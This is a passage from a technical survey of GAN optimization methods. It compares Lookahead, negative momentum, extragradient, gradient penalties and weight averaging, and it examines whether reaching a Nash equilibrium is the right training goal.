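Lookahead corrects rotation without a second gradient and without a prediction of the next one. It was originally a method for training single networks, and Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead–Minmax*, adapted it to games. The procedure wraps around any ordinary optimizer:

1. Copy the current weights of both networks. The originals are the slow weights and the copies are the fast weights.
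2. Train the fast weights for k steps with the ordinary optimizer.
3. Move the slow weights of both networks a fraction α of the way towards the fast weights.
4. Restart the fast weights from that point.

If the fast weights travel around a circle, a point on the straight line between where they started and where they stopped is closer to the center. Chavdarova and colleagues worked this out for the θφ game with k = 2, where one round of Lookahead multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − αη²)² + 4α²η². This factor is below one whenever α is less than 2/(4 + η²), so simultaneous gradient steps with Lookahead converge under that condition.

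How well it works depends on how far the fast weights travel around the circle. The same calculation extends to any k, and with η = 0.1 and α = 0.5 it gives the following results.

| Inner steps k | Portion of a lap | Factor on squared distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1.00003 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.963 |
| 31 | 49% | 0.008 |
| 63 | 100% | 1.40 |

After half a rotation, the fast weights are almost directly opposite their starting point, and the midpoint falls close to the equilibrium. One round of 31 gradient calls removes more than 99% of the squared distance to the equilibrium, while 31 optimistic updates remove about 27%. After a full rotation, the midpoint is no closer to the equilibrium, because the fast weights have returned to roughly the same direction, only farther out. A network with many weights rotates at many speeds at once, so no single k can suit all of them. Chavdarova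 and colleagues also tried a nested version, with a short cycle inside a long one.

The experiments trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and 500,000 iterations. All methods used Adam, and α was 0.5. The value of k was 5 when the method wrapped alternating Adam and 5,000 when it wrapped the extragradient version. The table again gives the best FID reached during training.

| CIFAR-10, FID | No averaging | Exponential average | Exponential average of slow weights |
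|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating Adam | 21.37 ± 1.60 | 16.92 ± 1.16 | – |
| Extragradient with Adam | 18.49 ± 0.99 | 15.47 ± 1.82 | – |
| Lookahead, alternating Adam | 16.74 ± 0.46 | 13.98 ± 0.47 | 12.67 ± 0.57 |
| Lookahead, extragradient with Adam | 15.25 ± 0.30 | 14.68 ± 0.30 | 13.39 ± 0.23 |

The team highlighted its best single run, which reached 12.19, and compared it with 14.73 for BigGAN. BigGAN receives the class of each image as an input and is much larger, with 158.3 million weights against 5.1 million here. It also used minibatches of 2,048 rather than 128. The mean of 12.67 also beats BigGAN's figure, but the networks differ, so the optimizer does not account for all of the improvement. The team's list of published results also weakens an earlier claim by Gidel and colleagues, who had presented their Inception Score of 8.47 as an advance on the previous best of 8.2. The list includes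 a score of 8.80 for Progressive GAN, published in 2018.

The first two rows of the table show a later test of the extragradient step itself. Extragradient improved FID by almost three points without averaging and by about one and a half with it, although the second gap is within the spread between seeds. On the other datasets, without averaging, extragradient and alternating Adam were nearly level on ImageNet images reduced to 32 pixels (15.48 and 15.63) and exactly level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, extragradient did much better, at 4.08 against 7.84. Lookahead's gains were more consistent, as it improved the mean FID of both optimizers on all four datasets without averaging.

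Some of these differences arose because the baselines diverged sooner. They eventually diverged on every dataset except MNIST, despite five discriminator updates per generator update, while the Lookahead versions diverged only a few times and later in training. MNIST is therefore better for comparing quality alone. Without averaging, Lookahead cut the FID of alternating Adam on MNIST from 0.094 to 0.053. With exponential averaging, Lookahead scored 0.029 and alternating Adam 0.031, so averaging alone gave almost all of the benefit once training was stable.

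Chavdarova and colleagues also offered evidence that real networks rotate. When they set k to 10,000 on the small ImageNet images, FID fell sharply at each step back, as it would if the fast weights had been circling something better. The drops suggest rotation but don't prove it, because a step to the midpoint also averages out minibatch noise, which would lower FID even without rotation. The team credits Lookahead with both effects. Their analysis of the MNIST networks is more specific. They computed the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how both players' gradients change near the final weights, where imaginary parts indicate rotation, and found no imaginary parts at the points Lookahead reached.

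Lookahead's success supports the premise of the extragradient method, that rotation hampers GAN training. But Lookahead with alternating Adam had a lower mean FID on CIFAR-10 than the extragradient method did, at half the computing time per iteration. Compared with ordinary training, Lookahead also requires one more copy of the weights, an occasional interpolation, and a choice of two settings, k and α.

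Pethick, Xie and Cevher (2023), in *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation*, later supplied theory for that interpolation. The theory rests on nonexpansive maps, which never move two points farther apart. A rotation is one example. Repeating it keeps a point circling the center, but moving only halfway to its result each time brings the point to the center. An implicit gradient step is also nonexpansive in a monotone game. Their method, relaxed approximate proximal point (RAPP), approximates such a step with several ordinary ones and then moves part of the way to the result. They proved convergence rates for its last iterate in games that violate monotonicity to a limited degree. Replacing the inner optimizer in RAPP yields the Lookahead family, and they proved that Lookahead converges in a related class of games even when the inner optimizer is plain gradient descent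 for one player and ascent for the other. In their GAN experiments, interpolation again helped, in both RAPP and Lookahead. In these games, then, practitioners can add a correction for rotation around the optimizer they already use.

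## The case that tuned Adam and regularization already do the work

Lookahead damps rotation from outside the optimizer, and several more familiar techniques also damp it. Around the time Optimistic Adam appeared, GAN researchers were already lowering Adam's β1, alternating the two players' updates, adding gradient penalties and averaging the generator's weights. A skeptic about the new optimizers can therefore agree that rotation is harmful but argue that these techniques already damp most of it, leaving little for a new update rule to remove. The skeptic would also argue that the published wins came against baselines without enough damping. For example, Daskalakis and colleagues ran their Adam baseline on images at β1 = 0.5, as did Gidel, Berard and colleagues.

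### How negative momentum imitates optimism

Classical momentum adds a multiple β of the previous step to the current one:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − s·F(ωₜ) + β·(ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁)

Set β to −1/2 and the step size s to 2η. Substituting each earlier step into the next gives a total step of

−2ηF(ωₜ) + ηF(ωₜ₋₁) − (η/2)F(ωₜ₋₂) + (η/4)F(ωₜ₋₃) − …

The first two terms are the optimistic update. The remaining terms alternate in sign, and their coefficients halve each time. Adam with β1 = −1/2 and a learning rate of 4η/3 produces the same series, apart from Adam's denominators and bias correction.

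The leftover terms are small, but in the θφ game they determine whether the pair converges. The outcome depends on A, the average age in steps of the gradients used in an update, weighted by their coefficients after scaling these to add up to one. A plain gradient step has A = 0. Adam has A = β1/(1 − β1), which is 1 at β1 = 0.5. The optimistic update has A = −1, so it acts roughly like a gradient from one step in the future. When both players use the same rule and η is small, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 + η²(1 + 2A). The pair therefore spirals inward only if A is below −1/2.

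| Simultaneous update on the θφ game, η = 0.1, denominators fixed at 1 | Average age A | Factor on squared distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, β1 = 0.5 | 1 | 1.028 |
| Adam, β1 = 0 | 0 | 1.010 |
| Adam, β1 = −0.5 | −1/3 | 1.003 |
| Adam, β1 approaching −1 | approaching −1/2 | approaching 1 |
| Optimistic | −1 | 0.990 |

With small steps, lowering β1 greatly slows the outward spiral, but no permitted value reverses it. This behavior underlies the theorem by Feng and colleagues that simultaneous Adam diverges on bilinear games at every β1. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Adam on Cycles*, McWilliams and Gemp simulated Adam on the same game for 100,000 iterations and let its denominators change. It settled into a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the loop was wider at higher β1.

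Alternating updates supply the missing half step because the discriminator responds to the generator's new weights. Its gradient has an age of −1 and the generator's has an age of 0. The average is −1/2, which is why alternating steps without momentum neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) proved in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* that alternating steps converge geometrically on bilinear games when one player has momentum −1/2 and the other has none. In the θφ game at η = 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.2% per step with this momentum, compared with 1% for the optimistic update.

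The theorem about simultaneous Adam is weaker evidence against the skeptic's position than it first appears. It does not cover alternating updates, which *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) describes as standard in GAN training. It also does not cover games in which each player's own loss has some curvature, where Adam can converge.

### What lowering β1 does to real GANs

Feng and colleagues trained WGAN-GPs with a ResNet and with a plainer convolutional network (CNN) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs. They kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and β2 at 0.9 and varied β1. The table shows some of their final Inception Scores.

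| Inception Score | β1 = 0.5 | β1 = 0.3 | β1 = 0 | β1 = −0.3 | β1 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 4.70 | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| ResNet, STL-10 | 4.45 | 4.86 | 6.45 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 6.32 | 6.80 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| CNN, STL-10 | 6.78 | 7.18 | 7.59 | 7.79 | 7.52 |

Removing momentum accounts for most of the improvement. Making it negative adds much less, and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet the extra gain of 0.07 is far smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. If these numbers carried over to the earlier comparisons, an Adam baseline at β1 = 0.5 would have been at a large disadvantage.

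Feng and colleagues' results do not carry over directly to well-tuned baselines. Gidel, Berard and colleagues scored 7.51 on CIFAR-10, also with a ResNet, using simultaneous Adam at β1 = 0.5 after searching over learning rates. One likely reason for the gap is that, in Feng and colleagues' model, the largest stable learning rate at β1 = 0.5 is only a third of that at β1 = 0, so using the same learning rate for all settings puts higher values of β1 at a disadvantage. Their table is good evidence that β1 matters at a given learning rate, but it probably exaggerates how much a well-tuned baseline loses by keeping β1 at 0.5.

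Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation for why a low β1 helps. Their equations contain a term, caused by the finite step size, that tends to make each player's update increase the size of the other player's gradient. A smaller β1 or a larger β2 weakens this term. In the GAN runs, both changes reduced average gradients and generally raised Inception Scores. For example, raising β2 from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the score of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.27 to 7.09. In ordinary minimization, the opposite changes, a larger β1 or a smaller β2, reduce gradients.

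The most relevant comparison is in an appendix by Feng and colleagues, who trained a self-attention GAN on CelebA with Adam and with an optimistic method and measured FID. The optimistic method beat Adam with β1 of zero or more, but it did not beat Adam with negative β1. The CNN on CIFAR-10 gave the same ordering. A skeptic would predict this, since an existing setting of Adam matched the new method. But the CelebA runs lasted only 10,000 steps, fewer than a GAN usually needs to approach its best quality, so they mainly compare progress early in training. The optimistic method also beat Adam at every value of β1 that practitioners commonly use.

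The earlier evidence for negative momentum is suggestive but limited. In the negative-momentum paper, Gidel and colleagues trained ResNet GANs on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with alternating updates. They fixed the generator's momentum at 0.5, tried a grid of momentum values and step sizes for the discriminator, and found that negative discriminator momentum generally gave better samples. They used the original saturating loss, which most practitioners avoid. They also suggested that negative momentum helps by slowing the discriminator down so that more gradient reaches the generator, in which case part of the benefit is unrelated to rotation.

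In other experiments, a low β1 was not always best. McWilliams and Gemp trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss and five seeds per setting. At a minibatch size of 128, values of β1 from 0.5 to 0.7 gave a better FID than 0.4 or 0.8, and 0.1 did poorly. At a minibatch size of 64, 0.8 was also among the best, which they attribute to the noisier gradients of smaller minibatches. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* lets the momentum coefficient be a complex number, so the influence of a past gradient changes sign as it ages. On a small two-dimensional dataset, a broad range of complex coefficients beat every real one, positive or negative, and the best was close to a positive real number. Tuning Adam therefore means searching over β1 for each loss, architecture and minibatch size, and the best value is sometimes 0.5.

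### The toy game with a penalty

The θφ game has no damping at all, which makes it the most favorable case for a new optimizer. Subtracting a penalty on the discriminator's weight gives a more realistic test:

min over θ, max over φ of θφ − φ²/2

The equilibrium is still (0, 0). The generator's step is unchanged, but the discriminator now moves by η(θ − φ), so the penalty pulls φ towards zero. In the long run, a simultaneous gradient step multiplies the squared distance by an average of 1 − η + η². At η = 0.1 that is 0.910, compared with 1.010 without the penalty. The optimistic update and extragradient both give 0.899.

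At this step size, the optimistic update keeps a small advantage and needs no extra gradient calls. Extragradient does worse than plain steps because it uses two gradient calls to reach 0.899, while two plain steps reach 0.828 with the same number of calls. The ranking changes at η = 0.5.

| Penalized game, factor on squared distance per two gradient calls | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient, two steps | 0.828 | 0.5625 |
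| Optimistic, two steps | 0.809 | 0.25 |
| Extragradient, one step | 0.899 | 0.4375 |

At η = 1 the order changes again. Plain steps circle forever and the optimistic update diverges, while extragradient lands exactly on the equilibrium in a single update. (From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 1), where the slope is 1 in θ and 0 in φ, and applying these slopes from (1, 0) gives (0, 0).) The exact landing is a coincidence of this penalty strength, but the example shows how completely the choice of learning rate can determine a comparison. A researcher testing all three methods would conclude that extragradient wastes computation if they used a rate of 0.1, and that it is the only method that works if they used 1.

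The strength of the penalty also matters. With a general penalty of (γ/2)φ² and γ below 2, the squared-distance factor for a plain step is 1 − γη + η², so plain steps converge only if η is smaller than γ. For small steps, extragradient converges faster per gradient call once η exceeds roughly γ/3. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. At much larger γ, the discriminator responds so weakly that the generator gets little signal. With γ = 10 and η = 0.1, for example, the squared distance shrinks by only about 2% per step.

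Whether a new optimizer helps therefore depends on how large the steps are relative to the damping. Consistent with this, Gidel, Berard and colleagues found that ExtraAdam's advantage grew at high learning rates. So researchers have to tune the learning rate and the penalty for each method before they can learn much about the update rule from a difference in scores.

### Gradient penalties that damp rotation

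The penalty in the toy game has a counterpart for real networks. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the Dirac-GAN, in which all the data are at zero, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with slope φ. With the WGAN loss, this is the θφ game. The discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, and nothing in the loss flattens it at that point, so it pushes the generator past zero.

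They argue that the same thing happens with photographs. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The loss constrains the discriminator on that surface but leaves its slope perpendicular to the surface free, and this slope can keep pushing a perfect generator away. Their remedy, the R1 penalty, charges the discriminator for any slope at real data:

R1 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²], averaged over real samples x

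In the Dirac-GAN this is (γ/2)φ², the penalty worked through above. A companion penalty, R2, has the same form but averages over generated samples.

R1 resembles the penalty in WGAN-GP, but it pushes the slope towards 0, the correct value at equilibrium, instead of towards 1. Mescheder and colleagues found that neither clipped WGAN nor WGAN-GP converges on the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. This strengthens the skeptic's case considerably, because Daskalakis and colleagues, Gidel, Berard and colleagues, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues all ran their CIFAR-10 comparisons on one of these two losses, and so measured the benefit of correcting rotation where the loss had not already removed it.

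For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous and alternating gradient steps with an R1 or R2 penalty converge at a geometric rate if they start close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. It covers plain gradient steps, not Adam. In tests on four two-dimensional datasets with six architectures, the penalties did slightly better than no penalty or WGAN-GP, with the learning rate and penalty strength tuned for each method. The difference was larger on images. Training without a penalty soon collapsed on the thousand classes of ImageNet and on face photographs 1,024 pixels wide, while training with R1 stayed stable on both.

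Convergence near an equilibrium does not help if training diverges before getting there. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained a small ResNet on StackedMNIST, a dataset that combines handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common classes. With R1 alone, training diverged early, and varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent it. The discriminator's gradients exploded on generated images, where R1 does not penalize them. Adding R2 made training stable. With both penalties, the network produced 693 of the 1,000 classes when trained with the ordinary GAN loss, and all of them when trained with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image against a real one.

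Huang and colleagues built a new baseline generator, R3GAN, on this combination of relativistic loss and two penalties. Its optimizer is ordinary Adam with the following settings:

- β1 is 0 throughout.
- β2 rises from 0.9 to 0.99 early in training. A constant 0.999, the usual value for single networks, caused instability on ImageNet.
- The learning rate falls from 0.0002 to 0.00005 on all datasets except StackedMNIST, where it stays at 0.0002.
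- The penalty strength γ falls to a tenth of its initial value.
- An exponential moving average of the generator's weights produces the final images.

The researchers who built R3GAN knew of the work on negative momentum but decided against using it, because the best negative value would be "another challenging hyperparameter" to tune. R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on face photographs 256 pixels wide, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier generator. On CIFAR-10, with class labels as an input, it reached 1.96.

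These scores are far better than any in the optimizer papers, but the optimizer explains little of the improvement. In shorter runs on the face photographs, switching to the new loss improved FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernizing the networks then improved it to 7.05. R3GAN shows that Adam without momentum, combined with penalties and averaging, is enough to train a competitive GAN. It leaves open whether an optimistic update would have improved the same network or trained it faster.

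### Averaging the generator's weights

The last item on that list damps rotation in a different way, by leaving the training itself alone. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, studied the exponential moving average, which a program updates after each training step and never feeds back into training:

θ_avg ← β·θ_avg + (1 − β)·θ

They prefer an exponential moving average to a uniform average because early weights come from a different stage of training and can make the result worse. Tuning the decay β also takes little compute, since a single training run can maintain averages for several values of β.

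Yazıcı and colleagues worked out that when a pair of weights travels around a fixed circle, their average travels around a much smaller circle and never reaches the center. For alternating steps in the θφ game with η = 0.1, a decay of 0.999 reduces the radius to about 1% of the original. The reduction depends on how fast the weights rotate. If the coupling between the players is 100 times weaker, a lap takes 100 times as long, and the same average keeps about 70% of the radius. A longer average would shrink the circle further, but it would also include older weights.

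On a dataset of points in 16 clusters, with five repetitions, Yazıcı and colleagues compared ordinary training plus an exponential average with Optimistic Adam, a penalty centered on zero like R1, and consensus optimization, which adds the squared gradients of both players to the objective. The exponential average came closest to the true distribution. It also improved the other three methods when applied to them, so Yazıcı and colleagues concluded that none of the three had fully stopped circling. That inference is plausible but not certain, because averaging, like Lookahead, also reduces minibatch noise.

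The same result suggests that averaging does not make optimism redundant, since the two can be combined, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10.

### What Adam contributes besides momentum

If zero or negative momentum is best, Adam's popularity among GAN researchers needs explaining. In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022) separated the direction of Adam's steps from their length by building hybrid optimizers. Some took the length from Adam and the direction from plain stochastic gradient steps, and others did the reverse. They found that the length was the key to Adam's success.

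They then tried a simpler rule, which divides each gradient by its own size so that the learning rate alone sets the step length. On several datasets, it recovered Adam's performance. In a simplified theoretical setting, they proved that networks trained with this rule learn every cluster in the data, while the same networks trained with plain gradient steps miss some clusters whatever the learning rates. Normalizing helps because it keeps the generator and discriminator moving at the same pace, so that one doesn't change quickly while the other barely changes.

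On this account, GANs are hard to train in large part because of an imbalance of speed, which Adam already corrects and an optimistic correction does not. That would help explain why most comparisons of the new methods on images added them to Adam or another adaptive optimizer. Rotation can still cause problems, however. For instance, normalized steps of constant length cannot settle at the equilibrium of the θφ game, because they do not shrink as the weights approach it.

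### Changing the game and hiding the circling

Advocates of the new optimizers have a reply to each remedy. A penalty, they can point out, makes training converge by altering the objective, and Yazıcı and colleagues note that this may move the solution. It does not in the penalized toy game, because the discriminator's weight is zero at the equilibrium and the penalty has nothing to act on. Suppose, though, that the generator has a second goal, which adds a term aθ to the loss:

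min over θ, max over φ of θφ + aθ − (γ/2)φ²

Without the penalty, the equilibrium is at θ = 0 and φ = −a. With the penalty, φ is still −a but θ moves to −γa. This gives the generator a permanent error proportional to the strength of the penalty, and a better optimizer would only reach the wrong point faster. Optimistic and extragradient updates on the original game don't introduce this error.

Real GANs may well be in this position. Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence for generators that can match the data exactly, and left the case where they cannot to future work. For someone who wants good pictures, a shifted equilibrium matters little if the pictures improve, as they did in the experiments with R1. The objection is stronger when the goal is to solve the original objective. Penalties also slow each discriminator update. Huang and colleagues tried to save computation by applying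 their penalties once every eight minibatches. FID became slightly worse on photographs, and training failed completely on StackedMNIST.

Averaging the weights leaves the game unchanged, but it doesn't make the networks converge. Yazıcı and colleagues proved that near an equilibrium, the averaged weights are stable if and only if the underlying training is stable. If the weights spiral outward, the average eventually follows them, and the discriminator is trained throughout against a generator that is still circling.

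Negative momentum avoids both objections because it changes neither the objective nor the weights used for evaluation. But it is so similar to the optimistic update that its success supports the diagnosis behind optimism as much as it supports Adam. It also doesn't make the extragradient step unnecessary. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) combined the two on bilinear problems and found that momentum should be negative in the update but can be positive in the trial step, where it extends the lookahead.

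## The case that reaching an equilibrium is the wrong goal

Supporters of the new optimizers and of tuned Adam disagree about how to damp rotation, but both want the two networks to settle at an equilibrium. Some researchers doubt that this aim matters. They found good generators at points that are not Nash equilibria, which suggests that an optimizer can approach equilibrium faster without producing better images. If they are right, practitioners lost little by ignoring the new methods.

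### Rotation in trained networks

Most early evidence of rotation came from games with only a few weights. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for it in real GANs, with both the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP. They trained small networks on 10,000 points from a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions, a DCGAN on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. On the mixture, they used full-batch extragradient because plain gradient descent was unstable. On the image datasets, they ran both Adam and ExtraAdam. The landscapes looked similar with either optimizer, but Adam sometimes ended at unstable points, so the main results come from ExtraAdam.

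Their first measure, the path-angle, is taken along a straight line that runs from the initial weights to the best weights found in training and slightly beyond. At each point, they compute the cosine of the angle between the line and both players' combined gradient step. If the weights are simply drawn to the best point, the cosine switches from near 1 before that point to near −1 beyond it. If the weights rotate, the steps run almost at right angles to the line, so the cosine stays near 0 except for a bump close to the best point.

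The bump appears because the line never passes exactly through the equilibrium. In the θφ game, if the line misses the equilibrium by a distance d, the cosine has magnitude d/√(d² + x²) at a distance x from the point of closest approach. This is 1 at the closest point and about 0.1 at x = 10d. A plot with both a sign switch and a bump therefore indicates both attraction and rotation.

The path-angle needs only gradients, but it covers a single line. The second measure covers many directions at one point by using the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how both players' gradients change when any weight changes. If an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a positive real part, small gradient steps shrink a displacement in the corresponding direction, and an imaginary part makes the displacement rotate as well. The θφ game has eigenvalues ±i, so displacements only rotate. Adding the penalty −φ²/2 changes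 the eigenvalues to (1 ± i√3)/2, so displacements rotate and shrink.

Berard and colleagues found a bump in the path-angle for every GAN they trained, and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the path-angle also switched sign. The eigenvalues of the non-saturating GANs clustered near the imaginary axis, while those of WGAN-GP lay further to the right, as expected if the gradient penalty damps rotation. Gradients near the end points were small, and most of the points were stable. On MNIST, ExtraAdam ran with β1 = 0.9, far above the value at which it starts to spiral outward in the θφ game, so the networks presumably had damping of their own. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* also reports that a GAN had a mixture of real and imaginary eigenvalues, which grew and spread out during training.

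These measurements support the case for the new optimizers because they show that the problem those optimizers address occurs in the kind of networks used to test them. Berard and colleagues concluded that their results justify methods that handle rotation, including extragradient, optimism, averaging and gradient penalties.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Berard and colleagues' other finding weakens that case, because it shows that ExtraAdam's good image scores cannot be due to reaching a Nash equilibrium. At a local Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss cannot curve downward in any direction while the discriminator stays fixed. They checked this by computing the largest eigenvalues of each player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its own loss. Where training ended, the generator's Hessian had significant negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point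 and could have lowered its loss by changing only its own parameters. For the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

A small game explains how training can settle at such a point. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, used

min over x, max over y of x² + 10xy + y²

In the game with payoff x² + 10xy + y², x minimizes and y maximizes. If x stays at 0, the payoff is y², so y = 0 is the maximizing player's worst choice. But if y moves to 1, x can answer with −5, and the payoff falls to 25 − 50 + 1 = −24. With step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, simultaneous gradient steps converge to (0, 0), and in the long run each step reduces the squared distance to that point by about 7%. If only y trains, it diverges from almost every starting point.

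### Games with no equilibrium to reach

Some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) starts with the case where a generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. That generator and a constant discriminator then form a Nash equilibrium. But reproducing a finite training set exactly means memorizing it, which the normalization used in modern generators usually prevents.

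Some GANs have no Nash equilibrium to reach. Suppose the data are normally distributed with a standard deviation above 1, and the generator is linear and normalized so that it cannot stretch standard normal noise. The generated distribution is then always too narrow. In this setting, the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator provably has no Nash equilibrium, and neither does a one-dimensional WGAN.

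In the WGAN case with σ = 2, the best generator leaves the noise unchanged and centered on zero. Since the real data are more spread out, the best discriminator against it is D(x) = |x|, which gives higher scores to points farther from zero. Against this discriminator, shifting all the generator's samples by 3 lowers its loss from about 0.80 to −1.40, although the samples then match the data much worse. If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator is −|x|, the generator cannot lower its loss by shifting its samples, and an equilibrium exists even though the generator is imperfect.

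Farnia and Ozdaglar observed the same behavior in real networks. They trained a clipped WGAN, a WGAN-GP and a GAN with spectral normalization (which limits how much each discriminator layer can stretch its input) on MNIST and on the CelebA face photographs. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly and its images deteriorated completely. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) reports the same result on CIFAR-10, and both positive and negative eigenvalues in the generator's Hessian.

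The freezing test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a generator and discriminator circling a true equilibrium would also fail it. In the θφ game, for example, if the discriminator is frozen at φ = 0.01, the generator can lower its loss without limit by moving θ in one direction. The Hessians are more informative because they rule out a local minimum whether or not the weights are still moving.

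Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a different target, the proximal equilibrium, which takes account of the discriminator's ability to respond. They replace the game's value V(G, D) with

max over D′ of V(G, D′) − λ‖D′ − D‖²

and look for a Nash equilibrium of the new game. A very large λ stops the discriminator from adjusting, which recovers the ordinary Nash equilibrium. As λ approaches zero, the discriminator can respond freely, so the generator effectively moves first and the discriminator second. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the best generator in a WGAN is part of a proximal equilibrium.

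Researchers still analyze whether new methods converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), for example, proves that a penalty pulling the generator towards a running average of itself makes training converge in the Dirac-GAN. In that game the generator can match the data exactly, so an equilibrium exists.

### Learning without descending a divergence

Other researchers question whether the theoretical optimum explains how GANs learn. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) placed real and generated data on separate parallel lines, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient, and trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss. The generated line moved onto the real one. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions, but gradient penalties improved it, including one designed for the Wasserstein loss. Using 100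 discriminator updates per generator update gave worse results than using 1, 5 or 10, so bringing the discriminator closer to its optimum did not always help.

Fedus and colleagues concluded that training need not reduce any divergence at every step. They still described training as approaching a Nash equilibrium, so their experiments undermine one account of how it does so but don't show that equilibrium is the wrong goal.

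Schäfer and colleagues point out that an unrestricted discriminator can learn to recognize the finite set of real images and then reject every generator equally. Limiting the discriminator's slope avoids this, but it requires a measure of distance between images, and the usual pixel-by-pixel distance matches human perception poorly. They therefore attribute good images to the training process itself. They use the term "implicit competitive regularization" for stable points, such as (0, 0) in their small game, that exist only because both players train at once. They suggest that this process favors generators whose flaws the discriminator learns slowly, and that such flaws are also hard for people to see.

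They tested parts of this account. On MNIST, they trained a GAN until its images were good, then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator. The discriminator's loss dropped to almost zero, whereas the loss stayed stable when both networks continued training. On CIFAR-10, they stopped training at various points and trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. Every discriminator eventually became almost perfect, but those trained against generators with higher Inception Scores improved more slowly. This correlation fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that simultaneous training selects the better generators.

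### Why rotation can still matter

Rotation can prevent training from reaching good generators even if they are not at Nash equilibria. One example is the game x² + 10xy + y² when both players use a step size of 0.03.

| Update, both step sizes 0.03 | Long-run factor on squared distance from (0, 0) per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | 1.086 |
| Extragradient | 0.921 |
| Optimistic | 0.904 |

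Plain gradient descent-ascent can spiral outward where the optimistic and extragradient updates both converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, proved that for small steps and under mild assumptions, every stable point of plain descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic update. The stable points of plain descent-ascent include every local min-max solution and sometimes others. Optimism thus adds stable points without favoring Nash equilibria among them. It could therefore improve images for reasons unrelated to Nash equilibrium, but convergence alone is little evidence of the quality of the point reached.

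The players' relative speeds also affect which points are stable. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves that as the maximizing player's learning rate grows relative to the minimizing player's, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent become local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. At such a point, the generator does as well as it can locally, given that the discriminator will respond. In Schäfer and colleagues' game, swapping the step sizes so that the maximizing player is faster makes plain training diverge rapidly from (0, 0), which is not a minimax point.

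Schäfer and colleagues' own remedy is closely related to extragradient. In competitive gradient descent, each player accounts for the step its opponent is choosing at the same time. On the θφ game, this is exactly the implicit step that extragradient approximates. On CIFAR-10, an adaptive version with the WGAN loss and no regularization reached a higher Inception Score than every combination of Adam and regularizer they tried. They attribute this to stronger implicit regularization, but damping the rotation would be expected to produce the same improvement. The method took considerably more computation than Adam with spectral normalization because each step requires solving a system of equations.

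### Measuring how far an opponent could exploit the result

The Inception Score and FID cannot settle the dispute, since neither measures convergence and both ignore the discriminator. The duality gap measures directly how much each player could gain against the other's current weights:

gap(θ, φ) = max over φ′ of V(θ, φ′) − min over θ′ of V(θ′, φ)

The duality gap is the objective's value when the current generator faces the strongest possible discriminator, minus its value when the current discriminator faces the strongest possible generator. The gap is never negative and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the θφ game with both weights between −1 and 1, it equals |θ| + |φ|, so it stays well above zero for a pair that keeps circling. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues proved in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (2018) that, for the original GAN with networks of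 unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data.

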